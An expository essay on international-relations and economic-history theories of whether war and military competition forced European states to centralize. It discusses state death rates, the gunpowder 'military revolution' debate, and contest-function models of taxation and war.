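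The study is also limited as evidence for compulsion because Milner and Solstad counted physical things, such as kilometers of track, and did not examine management practices, education, or forms of government. Their results suggest that rivalry speeds up the adoption of devices, but do not show whether it makes states centralize.

### How often states die

Selection by defeat has little effect unless states fail fairly often. Political scientists call such failure *state death*, which *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) defines as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of how often it happens and why. According to Knowt's study notes on her 2004 article, *State Death in the International System*, 50 of 202 states died between 1816 and 2003, most of them by violence. Her later book, *State Death*, notes that nearly half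 the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. That share is higher because many of the 202 states were founded later and had less time to die.

Losing half the states in about 190 years is a loss of a little under 0.4 percent a year. Suppose that states without some arrangement disappeared at this rate, that states with it never disappeared, and that the survivors filled the gaps. The arrangement would then take about 1,200 years to spread from 10 percent of states to 90 percent, by the formula in the previous section. Even this overstates the speed of selection, because some of the states that disappeared merged into larger ones without being conquered.

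Since 1945 violent state death has almost stopped. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

The pattern of state deaths before 1945 also poses a problem for Waltz. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states between two rivals were in the most danger. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A state's power was only weakly related to its survival. If location mattered more than strength, many of these deaths did little to favor one military or political arrangement over another, like the deaths of unlucky clans in New Guinea.

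Counting only recognized states may miss some of the selection. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes newer data by Douglas Lemke on groups that have held territory at some point since 1810, including many that never won recognition. Defeat raised the risk of death for these groups too. But the sovereignty norm seems to have lowered death rates after 1945, and PRIO judges the findings more consistent with a rule-governed international society than with realism.

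### Losing rank or territory

Waltz answered that states can lose a great deal without dying. Similarly, in an industry with a few large firms, bankruptcies are rare, but some firms grow at the expense of others. Rendall agrees, and argues that survival is easy enough that Norway, Niger and North Korea all manage it, but remaining a great power is hard. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived.

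Rendall argues that the leading states are therefore the ones that behave as if they wanted as much influence as possible, whatever their leaders actually want. An arrangement doesn't have to be common to shape world politics, just as giant firms like Walmart set the terms of competition even though corner shops outnumber them.

This saves the selection argument but weakens the claim that adoption is compulsory. It implies strong pressure on countries that want to be great powers and much less on the rest. The Dutch no longer compete with the great powers, and many peoples would happily accept that position if the alternative were an arrangement they hated.

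States can survive a war and still lose territory. Bolivia survived the War of the Pacific but lost its whole coast to Chile, and Peru lost land in the south. Counts of state death include neither loss, though the prospect of one would worry most governments. Selection on territory could therefore have been much stronger than the rate of state death suggests, at least before 1945.

Small states are safer today than they were, but their safety depends partly on other states. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of larger states drove it out. While such help is likely, a small country can decline a military technology at little risk. If help became unlikely, the country might have to reconsider quickly.

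### Natural and cultural selection

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt distinguishes two processes that writers on competition often conflate. In natural selection, poorly adapted states fail and better-adapted ones take their place, whether or not anyone understands why. Cultural selection works through people's minds, as people imitate others or learn from them. Wendt equates it with Waltz's socialization.

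Wendt thinks natural selection probably mattered a great deal in early history. He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BCE, against about 200 today. Without institutions to restrain them, a few aggressive groups could force the rest to become aggressive or disappear. But the death rate of states fell sharply after 1648, even though wars continued and states remained very unequal in power. Wendt thinks this happened because states came to recognize each other's sovereignty and so limited their own aggression. With so few states dying, he argues, natural selection now has little effect, and most change comes from imitation and learning.

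Wendt argues that states learn who they are from how others treat them, so on his account the pressure of competition depends partly on how states regard each other. A state whose neighbor ignores its security will conclude that it has to look after itself, and its response will confirm the neighbor's suspicions. Two states can become enemies this way without either planning it. Waltz would answer that states have to assume the worst because nobody can protect them if they are wrong. Conquest has declined even though there is still no world government, which favors Wendt, but nuclear weapons and American power could also have made conquest less attractive.

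Wendt also distinguishes between imitating others for *material* success, meaning wealth or power, and imitating them for *status*. States copy what they admire, so an army may adopt a weapon or a style of organization because respected armies have it, even if it adds nothing to the country's security. What states admire also changes over time, and conquest, which once brought glory, now makes a government a pariah. Wendt cites work by the sociologist John Meyer and colleagues showing that states rapidly grew more alike in the late twentieth century without any material incentive connected with survival. Conquest had almost ceased by then, so fear of it is unlikely to explain why they did.

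Security and prestige can be hard to tell apart as motives in a single army. A government that copies for security should copy more when threatened and concentrate on whatever wins battles, while one that copies for prestige should focus mostly on what others can see. Chile's army showed signs of both. It adopted German training and weapons while it had a serious rival across the Andes, and it also adopted the German spiked helmet.

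## Gunpowder and the cost of war in early modern Europe

The armies of early modern Europe fought each other constantly, unlike the reformed armies of Chile and Argentina. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) notes that great powers were at war in about 95 percent of the years between 1500 and 1700. In those centuries cannon and muskets spread, armies grew, and some governments learned to collect far more tax.

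According to the best-known version of the *military revolution* thesis, cannon knocked down medieval walls, so engineers built fortresses that could withstand cannon fire. Sieges then took longer and needed bigger armies, and rulers had to find the money and officials to keep those armies in the field. If each of these steps is correct, gunpowder pushed Europe's governments to centralize whether or not their subjects wanted it.

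### Versions of the thesis

Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, proposed the military revolution thesis in a lecture at Belfast in 1955 and dated the revolution to 1560–1660. His argument began with tactics. Maurice of Nassau, who commanded the Dutch army, and King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden replaced huge squares of pikemen with thinner lines of musketeers who fired together. Soldiers needed long training to fight this way, and a government that had paid for the training had little reason to dismiss them when the campaign ended, so armies became permanent. Commanders with better troops attempted more ambitious campaigns, which required more men and put a heavier burden on civilians.

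Geoffrey Parker (1976), in *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*, accepted that armies had grown enormously but rejected most of Roberts's explanation. Spain already trained its recruits in garrisons and organized them in small units, and its supposedly outdated troops routed the Swedes at Nördlingen in 1634. The growth also began too early for Roberts's explanation, since Spain's army in the Netherlands had 86,000 men in 1574, when Maurice was six. Parker attributed the growth mainly to fortresses. In *The Military Revolution* (1988), he extended the period to 1500–1800 and argued that the same changes helped Europeans take control of a third of the world's land.

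*The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers, 1993) puts the most dramatic changes earlier and divides the revolution into several shorter ones. In the 1340s and 1350s foot soldiers became able to beat armored knights in open battle, and by the 1440s gunners could break castle walls. New fortresses then returned the advantage to defenders, and a revolution in the administration of war followed. Rogers thinks each revolution was an attempt to correct an imbalance that the previous one had created. *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (Parker, 2022) adopts this pattern of short bursts of change between long periods of stability. Parker dates effective siege artillery to the 1430s, fortresses that could resist it to the 1520s, larger field armies to the 1540s and volley fire to the 1590s.

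Jeremy Black places the major changes outside Roberts's century, either in the Middle Ages or after 1660. He also argues that stronger states came first and made the new armies possible, rather than the other way around.

### Cannon and fortresses

There is good evidence that cannon defeated medieval walls, because chroniclers recorded how long sieges lasted and why towns surrendered. Fourteenth-century guns were too weak to break walls, so gunners mostly fired over them to wreck the houses inside. In 1418 the English still needed seven months to starve out Cherbourg. Gunsmiths then made barrels longer, and powder makers began to form gunpowder into grains, which burned faster. By 1451 a French bombardment needed only five days to bring down the walls of Blaye. Harfleur held out against the English for more than three months in 1440 but surrendered to the French after 17 days in 1449. As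 Rogers points out, the English had a relatively weak siege train, which partly explains the difference at Harfleur.

Cannon favored central governments because few others could afford many guns. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and similar equipment. Old walls now gave much less protection to a nobleman who defied the king. By 1500, according to Parker, every major European state had powerful artillery to use against its neighbors or its rebellious subjects.

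Italian engineers, who saw more siege warfare than anyone else, responded with low, thick walls of earth faced with brick, and with angled bastions from which defenders could fire along the walls at anyone who came close. A besieger now had to surround the town and wait for its food to run out. Historians usually call this design the *trace italienne*, though Parker, who had used the term since 1972, has withdrawn it because he could not find it in any early modern text.

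Where these fortresses were common, as in Lombardy and the Low Countries, wars became strings of sieges, and battles often settled little. Commanders fought more battles in areas without such fortresses, as in central France and the British Isles. This comparison supports the link between fortresses and slow wars, but the fortified regions were also plains dominated by a few large towns, which would have encouraged sieges anyway.

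### Why armies grew

The argument that longer sieges led to larger armies is weaker. Parker argues that starving out a fortified town took a vast number of men, and the Emperor Charles V did bring 55,000 to Metz in 1552. But the English had starved out Cherbourg and Rouen with far fewer. If the new fortresses only restored defenders' old advantage, they can't by themselves explain why armies grew several times larger than medieval ones.

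Cheap infantry made larger armies possible. In the 1470s Swiss pikemen defeated the Duke of Burgundy, and infantry became more important in every army. A pikeman's basic equipment cost little more than a week's wages, so a ruler could arm almost any number of men. Parker writes that the road to larger armies was open, "but it only lay open", a point close to White's remark about the door. Armies did not grow much until the 1530s, more than fifty years later, and then stopped growing until the 1580s because no government could organize, pay and supply more men. The pike was a permissive technology, and a ruler had to use it on a large scale only once an enemy did.

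There is better evidence that armies copied each other. Maurice and Gustavus both overhauled their forces after their predecessors were disastrously defeated, and both borrowed from Spanish practice. English officers who had served with the Spanish army published its methods at home. In a 1594 letter to his cousin Maurice, Willem Lodewijk of Nassau described how musketeers could keep up continuous fire. The front rank would shoot, then walk to the back to reload while the next rank shot. Gustavus won at Breitenfeld in 1631 with volley fire, and 14 months later his Catholic enemies used it against him at Lützen.

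Volley fire's contribution is less certain. In 1976 Parker thought it had limited practical value until muskets improved. He now treats the Battle of Lützen as a turning point, partly because archaeologists found a mass grave there. Almost half of the 47 skeletons they analyzed have severe head injuries, many from bullets. Parker acknowledges that these men are a small sample of the more than 6,000 dead.

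*Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2010) compares the size of armed forces across Europe. The table adds the paper's army and navy figures together.

| Thousands of men | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 66 | 191 | 188 |
| France | 57 | 342 | 268 |
| Dutch Republic | – | 176 | 49 |
| Spain | 163 | 63 | 126 |
| Austria | 9 | 62 | 253 |
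| Prussia | – | 37 | 181 |
| Russia | – | 52 | 427 |
| Ottoman Empire | 140 | 160 | 150 |

Armies grew less uniformly than the phrase "military revolution" suggests. The five states with figures for 1550 had 435,000 men in total that year and 818,000 in 1700, less than double. Parker's 1976 article reports a tenfold increase between 1530 and 1710. Some of this gap comes from the choice of years. France was at peace in 1700, and Parker puts its army at 400,000 in the war that followed. Spain's army peaked at 300,000 in the 1630s, between the table's first two dates. Still, a tenfold rise describes some states' wartime armies much better than Europe as a whole. Spain and the Dutch Republic both survived even though they ended the period with smaller forces than they had once had.

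### Who paid for the armies

War grew more expensive even when armies stayed the same size. In 1596 Philip II's secretary of war estimated that the same number of troops cost three times as much as under the king's father, and general inflation was a large part of the reason. Campaigns also took longer. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* argues that historians underrate this, noting that a besieging army had to stay together until the town surrendered. Gennaioli and Voth put military costs at 80 percent or more of government spending on average.

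Governments that could not pay their troops risked losing their armies. Spanish troops mutinied so often that mutiny became almost an institution, and Swedish troops mutinied in 1633, soon after their greatest victories. The Dutch solved the problem with credit. Because their government always paid its interest, it could borrow a million florins in two days at 3 percent, and its army did not mutiny once during the war with Spain from 1621 to 1648. England adopted Dutch methods of finance after 1689 and could keep 90,000 men fighting overseas for years.

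Researchers measure *tax pressure* as the number of days' wages, at an unskilled city worker's rate, that the central government collected per inhabitant each year. Using Karaman and Pamuk's data, Gennaioli and Voth find that tax pressure in England rose about tenfold between 1500 and the 1780s, from 1.5 to 15.5, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, covered 12 states and found a strong pattern of gains everywhere except the Ottoman Empire and Poland-Lithuania. Most of the increase came before the Industrial Revolution, so modern economic growth cannot explain it.

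Tax pressure counts only money that reached the central government, so it measures centralization well but exaggerates how much more people paid. After 1660 England stopped *tax farming*, the sale of the right to collect taxes to private bidders. The treasury eventually received about 90 percent of what collectors took in, compared with about 40 percent in France before the Revolution.

The Ottoman government had long let cavalrymen collect rural taxes in return for military service. In the late sixteenth century these horsemen became less effective against Habsburg infantry with firearms, and the government needed cash for infantry of its own. It turned to tax farming, selling the right to collect taxes, usually for a year at a time at first and for life by the end of the seventeenth century. This raised money quickly but enriched the provincial families who collected the taxes, and some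 of them kept private armies. By one estimate, the central treasury's share of what taxpayers paid fell from 46 percent in 1527–28 to 25 percent in 1661–62.

After a round of fiscal reforms, the Ottomans held their own against Austria, Venice and Russia in the first half of the eighteenth century, but they lost most of their wars against Austria and Russia in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Karaman and Pamuk see low revenue as a major cause of these defeats, since the troops were often badly equipped and seldom paid on time, while military historians put more weight on organization and discipline. Poland fared worse. Its revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5 percent of England's in 1780, and its neighbors divided up the whole country.

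In both cases, local elites who stood to lose power under a stronger center blocked centralization. Ottoman sultans tried repeatedly to collect more revenue, but provincial families stopped them. In Poland, reforms failed because the assembly of nobles required unanimity, and the nobles eventually lost their country. Neither case therefore shows a government choosing against centralization.

### Whether strong states came first

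Parrott, in *The Military Revolution in Early Europe*, asks whether war changed states or the reverse. Waves of administrative reform came in the 1530s, the 1580s and the late seventeenth century. Armies grew in the same periods, so the timing does not show whether they forced governments to reform or whether reform let governments raise them.

Some of Parker's evidence supports Black. Armies stopped growing in the mid-sixteenth century because governments could not support more men, which suggests that a capable administration had to come first. Large gunpowder armies also did not require much central control, since rulers partly outsourced theirs during the Thirty Years' War. Between 1631 and 1634 about 300 private contractors were raising troops in Germany, and the greatest of them, Albrecht von Wallenstein, supplied entire armies. War departments displaced these contractors only later.

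If Black is right, gunpowder did not create the strong state. But a king who was already strong could use his revenue to build an army that his neighbors had to match, and they would face the same pressure whatever had made him strong. Black's objection therefore weakens the claim that a technology started the process more than it weakens the claim that competition spread it.

### Hoffman's tournament

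The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, argues that Europeans kept improving guns for centuries because western European rulers were in an unusual kind of competition, a winner-take-all tournament. A ruler who spends more on fighting has better odds of winning, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016). Having gunpowder and fighting often are not enough to explain the improvement. Gunpowder technology came from China, and armies across Asia used it expertly. War was common in premodern societies everywhere, as Scheidel (2017) observes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*

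In a simple version of the model, two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to be able to fight at all and then commits *z* units of resources, which cost *c* per unit. The first ruler wins with probability

*z*₁ / (*z*₁ + *z*₂).

Economists call a formula like this a *contest function*. If each ruler responds as well as possible to the other, the second expects to gain

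*P* × [*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)]² − *b*.

Suppose two rulers could fight over a prize worth 100. Fighting has a fixed cost of 10, and each unit of military resources costs either ruler 1. Each commits 25 units and expects to gain 15. If the second ruler's nobles resist taxation, so that each unit costs him 3, he would expect to lose 3.75 by fighting. He therefore stays out, and the first ruler has no reason to spend heavily. In Hoffman's account, armies learn by fighting, and heavier spending gives them more chances to find improvements, so weapons improve fastest when rivals are evenly matched and the prize is large.

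Hoffman's argument has four conditions. Wars must be frequent, rulers must spend heavily on them, they must rely on gunpowder instead of older weapons, and they must be able to adopt innovations easily, including those of their enemies. According to a review in Insight Turkey, he concludes that only western Europe met all four without interruption from 1400 onwards. China collected little tax and fought mainly against nomads. Karaman and Pamuk note that until the modern era, cavalry was the only effective defense against mounted archers from the steppe. Muskets were therefore often a poor use of a Chinese emperor's money. In Japan, the military competition ended when one regime unified the islands.

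The model accounts for these differences, but with only one winner to explain, other lists of conditions might fit equally well. The rulers in the model are also eager to compete. In the example, two evenly matched rulers could split the prize and get 50 each without a war, but they could not easily split glory. Kings enjoyed the glory while their subjects paid most of the cost. The reluctant participants were more likely to be taxpayers, or small princes who lived next to ambitious kings.

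### Sharman's critique

J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, denies that the military revolution explains Europe's conquests overseas. *Myths of military revolution* argues that its defining features were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas, and that Europeans expanded mainly by winning local allies and deferring to powerful non-Western rulers. The Asian Review of Books' review of his 2019 book *Empires of the Weak* gives several of his examples. Small, semi-private bands carried out most of the expansion, not large state armies. Until well into the eighteenth century, Europeans outside the Americas mostly held coastal ports, often with a local ruler's permission. In the Americas, disease had killed much of the population. The large forces that the Portuguese and the Habsburgs sent to North Africa failed. In 1698 Omani forces captured Portuguese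 Mombasa despite its European-style fortifications.

Parker replies that western European states claimed less than a tenth of the world's habitable land in 1500 and just over a third in 1775, and that this expansion still needs an explanation. He credits heavy artillery, fortresses, sailing warships and massed gunfire, used together. But much of the land they added was in Siberia and the Americas, where Europeans faced no large gunpowder empire. Parker concedes that Ottoman troops were firing in ranks by 1595 and that a Chinese manual of the 1630s illustrates the same method with muskets. He insists that volley fire in Europe descended from Willem Lodewijk's letter, but that origin doesn't show that Europeans had an advantage abroad.

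A stronger reply is that Europeans had better ships and, eventually, more money. In the 1790s the British East India Company, which taxed Bengal, had more revenue than any Indian state. Its wealth and control of the sea helped it defeat Mysore. But this was late in the period, and wealth and sea power don't show that new ways of fighting gave Europeans a decisive lead in Asia from the sixteenth century.

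Sharman's overseas examples, such as the Portuguese defeat at Mombasa, are weak evidence about the pressure within Europe, where rulers did face large armies, siege guns and modern fortresses. But he also doubts that early modern rulers could learn much from victory and defeat, which they often attributed to God, and this argument does apply to Europe. If they couldn't, imitation would have been an unreliable way for good methods to spread. The Catholic army at Lützen is a counterexample, since it was using volley fire little more than a year after Breitenfeld. Taxation was much harder to reform than tactics. The Ottoman government recognized in the sixteenth century that it needed more money for infantry, but two hundred years later most tax revenue still didn't reach it.

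## When the threat of war makes centralization pay

England and the Ottoman Empire both fought expensive wars for centuries, but only England learned to collect much more tax. Gennaioli and Voth explain the difference with a model in which the threat of war can encourage or discourage centralization. The effect depends mainly on how much winning a war depends on money, and on how strongly a ruler's own nobles, towns and provinces resist centralization.

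### Two rulers and their local power holders

In the model, each country consists of many districts. Each district has a local power holder, such as a nobleman, who taxes it and keeps the money. The power holders also tax trade between districts, and because each ignores the harm to the others, their combined taxes stifle trade. A ruler who takes over tax collection can set a single tax that lets trade continue, so output and revenue both rise. But the power holders lose their income, and the ruler has to buy them off or defeat them.

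The ruler starts with the districts that resist least, so each further district is harder to take over. Raising revenue *R* costs *cR*², where *c* is larger in a more divided country. If no war threatens, the ruler collects *R* in each of two periods and gains 2*R* − *cR*² overall, which is largest when *R* = 1/*c*. For example, the ruler collects 100 per period when *c* is 0.01, but 50 in a country twice as hard to centralize, where *c* is 0.02.

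Now suppose that there is a probability θ of war between a home ruler and a foreign one. War uses up both rulers' revenue in the first period. In the second period, the winner collects the revenue of both countries and the loser gets nothing. If the armies are the same size, the home ruler wins with probability

p = R_H^λ / (R_H^λ + R_F^λ),

where R_H is the home ruler's revenue and R_F the foreign ruler's.

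This is a contest function like Hoffman's, with an added exponent, λ, which economists call the *decisiveness* parameter because it determines how much an edge in resources raises the chance of winning. A ruler with 20 percent more revenue than the enemy wins about 55 percent of the time if λ is 1, 63 percent if λ is 3, and 86 percent if λ is 10. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas 2011) explains that the outcome becomes random, regardless of resources, as λ approaches zero, and that the stronger side always wins as λ grows without limit. Gennaioli and Voth treat the military revolution as a rise in λ, since fortresses, firearms and permanent armies made money more useful in war.

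Few losers in early modern Europe lost everything, but θ can also stand for the share of revenue at stake. That share was often substantial. During the Seven Years' War, Frederick the Great of Prussia took enough money from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania to cover a third to a half of his costs.

### Why a threat can discourage centralization

With war possible, the home ruler's expected gain becomes

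θp(R_H + R_F) + 2(1 − θ)R_H − cR_H².

The threat of war gives a ruler one reason to centralize and two reasons not to. The extra revenue from centralizing improves the ruler's chance of winning and taking the enemy's revenue. But the enemy may capture the extra revenue, and war uses up money that the ruler would otherwise have enjoyed.

If the two countries are equally hard to centralize, each ruler collects

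R* = (1/c)[1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3)].

The 3 in this formula is the sum of the two discouraging effects, with 1 from the risk of losing revenue and 2 from the expense of war. The threat of war therefore raises revenue only when λ exceeds 3. The table applies the formula to rulers who would each collect 100 in peacetime.

| λ | War certain (θ = 1) | Even chance of war (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 75 |
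| 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 125 |

When λ is 1, the certainty of war halves revenue. A ruler has little reason to fight the nobles for control of their taxes if a poorer neighbor has nearly an even chance of taking the revenue. Jia and Skaperdas note that economists often keep the exponent at or below 1 for technical reasons. In this model, doing so amounts to assuming that war discourages centralization between equals.

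When λ is above 1, there may be no equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices that neither ruler would want to change. The figure of 150 in the table is one such case, because each ruler would pay 225 to overcome local resistance and expect to collect only 150 after the war. Each would do better to raise nothing. The figure of 125 is an equilibrium. A threat of war can therefore encourage centralization when λ is above 3, but the formula doesn't hold for every combination of λ and θ.

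### How divided states fall behind

To study wars in which money matters a great deal, Gennaioli and Voth replace the curved contest function with a straight line:

p = 1/2 + λ(R_H − R_F).

Here λ is how much each extra unit of revenue adds to the chance of winning, so it is on a different scale from the exponent. The threat of war raises a ruler's revenue above the peacetime level if λ is greater than 3*c*/4. For equal rulers, this is the old threshold of 3 in different units. The straight line also makes it possible to work out what happens when one country is more divided than the other. Each ruler then has a different threshold.

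Take a cohesive country with *c* = 0.01 and a more divided one with *c* = 0.0125, and a 25 percent chance of war.

| Gain in chance of winning per extra unit of revenue | Cohesive ruler's revenue | Divided ruler's revenue | Divided ruler's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 80 | – |
| 0.5 percentage points | 93 | 72 | 40% |
| 0.85 percentage points | 103 | 78 | 29% |
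| 1 percentage point | 108 | 81 | 23% |

At 0.5 points, the threat of war makes both rulers collect less than in peacetime. At 0.85 points, only the ruler of the cohesive country collects more, and at 1 point both do. The ruler of the divided country becomes less likely to win in all three cases, even though resistance there is only a quarter stronger than in the cohesive country.

In this example the divided ruler falls behind but still collects more revenue as money becomes more decisive. The ruler gives up only under a further disadvantage. If the cohesive country is also much better at turning revenue into military strength, perhaps because it has a larger army, the divided ruler collects less and less as λ rises.

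Whether a weak state gives up completely depends partly on how resources translate into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that if the chance depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources, both sides will commit something in equilibrium, because even a tiny army would win the whole prize against an enemy with no forces. If the chance depends on the difference between their resources, the weaker side may submit. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a side that values the prize at 400 commits about 66 units, while its opponent, which values the prize at 100, commits none and keeps a 7 percent chance of success. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula suited conflicts with places of refuge, poor information and tired victors, which fairly describes many early modern wars.

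A state that drops out is still exposed to attack. In an extension of the model, Gennaioli and Voth let rulers decide whether to fight. When money matters little to winning, the poorer ruler starts the war, because the potential gain is large and the odds are not too bad. When money matters a lot, the richer ruler attacks, and strong states tend to take territory from weak ones. A state that refused to centralize might be fairly safe in the first case, but in the second it would risk losing its territory, as Poland did.

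A foreign threat could change these results by changing how much local power holders resist, an important effect left out here. The model treats them as too small to act together, so their resistance stays the same however dangerous the neighbors are. Real nobles might accept higher taxes from a king who protected them from someone worse, which would lower *c*, or they might side with the invader.

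### The evidence from battles

Gennaioli and Voth collected the results of 374 battles fought in Europe between 1500 and 1780, leaving out sieges and civil wars. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger lead in revenue didn't help. After 1650 the richer side usually won, and its chances grew with its lead. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of winning from 54.5 to 62.8 percent. Differences in population had no consistent effect.

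The evidence that money became *more* decisive is weak. Missing data reduced the main analysis to 257 battles, and only 38 of those in the comparison of periods took place before 1650. The coefficient on the revenue gap is 0.45 before 1650, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.62 afterwards, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference between the two is well within the margin of error. When Gennaioli and Voth left out battles involving allies, the coefficient was larger before 1650 (1.49) than after (0.66), though the earlier figure comes from just 22 battles. The analysis also omits sieges, which is a serious gap in a test of the military revolution.

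Even the later coefficient, 0.62, corresponds to an exponent of only about 1 in the original contest function, and at that level a threat of war would make equal rulers centralize less. However, the λ in the model describes whole wars, and a small advantage in each battle can add up. If a ruler with 20 percent more revenue has a 55 percent chance of winning each battle, that ruler has about a 63 percent chance of winning most of 13 battles, the same chance that an exponent of 3 would give. Money also lets a government raise another army after a defeat. The battle data are therefore not enough to determine whether early modern Europe crossed the threshold.

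Military spending seems to affect the outcome less in modern conflicts. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro 2025) studied conflicts since 1948 and found that 12 percent more military spending went with only a 0.52 percent higher chance of victory. With an exponent of 1, the same increase in spending would raise the chance of victory in an otherwise even war by almost 3 percentage points. But most of these conflicts were between governments and rebels, who can often survive by avoiding battle, so the result is a poor guide to wars between states.

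### The evidence from taxes

In a second test, Gennaioli and Voth estimated the decisiveness of money separately for each 50-year period and compared it with tax pressure. Their 53 observations each covered one country in one period. Where decisiveness was one standard deviation higher, tax per person was higher by 2.44 days' wages, compared with an average of 7.36. They classed countries as more or less divided by their area, their ethnic diversity and the number of independent states on their territory in 1300. Revenue responded about two and a half times as strongly in the less divided countries.

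Some states cut their taxes as competition intensified, which theories that war builds states everywhere would not predict. The share of cases in which tax pressure fell from one period to the next rose after 1650, from 12.5 percent to a third among divided states and from zero to 12.5 percent among cohesive ones.

These percentages rest on only a handful of cases. The analysis also has only one estimate per period of how decisive money was, about half a dozen in all, so anything else that grew over these centuries could produce the same correlation. On average, divided states also collected more tax as money became more decisive. Most of them fell behind without giving up, which fits the simpler version of the model better than the version in which divided states abandon the competition.

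Wealthier governments may also have chosen to fight more, so revenue could have caused war as well as the reverse. To address this, Gennaioli and Voth used wars among a country's neighbors to predict how often the country itself fought. Predicted warfare was associated with higher taxes, but neighbors' wars were a weak predictor. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the data fit their theory and are not trying to prove cause and effect.

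One rival explanation is that the Black Death left survivors with higher incomes, so rulers, who enjoyed war, had more to tax and more to spend on fighting. Gennaioli and Voth consider this in some detail and reply that revenue grew much faster than incomes, and that a general rise in incomes would not explain why states diverged. The growth of trade is harder to rule out, because in their own model it makes centralization more profitable even without a threat of war.

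*Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato 2025) offers a political explanation compatible with the model. In most western European monarchies, parliaments had to approve war taxes but kings decided how to spend them. Parliaments did not trust kings with the money and often refused it. As wars grew more expensive, this stalemate became harder to tolerate, and many countries ended it by giving one side control of both taxing and spending. The Ottoman sultan formally held both powers already, so he faced no such stalemate, although provincial families still kept much of the tax.

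### How limits on a ruler can help to build a state

A ruler who promises to share the new revenue will meet less resistance. Suppose a district yields 10 to its local power holder and would yield 20 to a ruler who unified the market. The cost of overcoming a power holder ranges evenly from nothing to four times what that person stands to lose. In the model, a ruler who keeps everything will centralize half the districts and collect an average of 10 per district across the country. If the law guarantees local power holders a quarter of the new revenue, each loses 5 instead of 10. The ruler will then centralize three quarters of the districts and collect an average of 11.25 after paying the power holders their share.

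This works only if the power holders believe the promise, and a ruler who can take the money back later will struggle to convince them. A parliament with real control over revenue makes the promise more credible. It limits the ruler's power, but it can still leave the central government with more money.

Cox and Dincecco, in *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess*, found evidence of this in ten European states over more than 250 years. They looked at when each state adopted budgets that were set by law, expired after a fixed term (usually a year), and were open to parliamentary audit. Such budgets were associated with a 36 to 44 percent increase in wartime spending per person, relative to peacetime. States and alliances with these budgets won 79 percent of their wars against opponents without them, excluding draws. Cox and Dincecco think it likely that some of this success came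 from choosing wars more carefully. They found no similar advantage from extending the vote.

Rulers could also centralize without accepting such limits. Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand (2024), in *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity*, found that German princes who set up central finance offices outside their parliaments' control were more likely to keep their territories, and that these offices helped make their states absolutist. In most territories where the stalemate between king and parliament ended, the king won. Cox and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of organizing resistance, since a king could take on one province at a time while his opponents had to cooperate. But war still forced these kings to bargain. In all but one of the absolutist monarchies that Cox and colleagues studied, the king's concessions to raise money for war included giving regional parliaments or towns control of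 some spending.

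## Whether war produced centralized states

The American sociologist Charles Tilly is the best-known defender of the *bellicist theory*, which holds that centuries of preparing for and fighting wars produced large, centralized modern states. In 1975 he summed it up as "War made the state, and the state made war." However, even absolutist kings had to bargain for money to fight their wars.

The claim that war produced large states is separate from the claim that it produced centralized ones. A king who conquers a province but lets it keep its own laws, assembly and tax collectors has enlarged his state without centralizing it. He can also centralize without gaining land, by replacing the nobles who collect taxes with his own officials. Historians test the first claim mainly with maps and the second with records of taxation and government, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the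 other.

### Tilly's theory and its forerunner

In Tilly's account, a ruler at war needed solders, food and weapons, and had to take them from people who did not want to give them up. That required tax collectors, record keepers, and troops to put down revolts. Much of this administration outlasted the war and made the next one easier to fight. Rulers gradually moved from *indirect rule*, in which local lords governed and taxed for them, to *direct rule* by their own officials. States that could not keep up lost territory, and some disappeared. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 by 1918. His earlier figure of 500 for 1500 is still cited, for example in First Things' *State-formation*. The difference suggests how much these counts depend on what qualifies as a state.

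The German historian Otto Hintze had already argued in *Staatsverfassung und Heeresverfassung* (1906) that states began as military organizations. He also thought the kind of force a country needed affected how it was governed. A country open to invasion by land needed a standing army, which its ruler could also use against his own subjects. A navy is of little use for that, so a sea power such as Britain had to get its taxes by consent. In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, Spruyt (2007) gives Prussia as an example of a country open to invasion by land. Its ruler and landowning nobles allied against the threat from Sweden, Austria and Russia, and the same alliance reduced the peasants to serfdom.

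Tilly also considered rulers' access to money. In northwestern Europe and northern Italy, rulers could draw on rich cities but needed the merchants' agreement. Rulers in Prussia and Russia had few such cities and relied more on coercion, while France combined the two methods. Tilly thought these states eventually became more alike because those that could raise large standing armies from their own populations gained an advantage in war.

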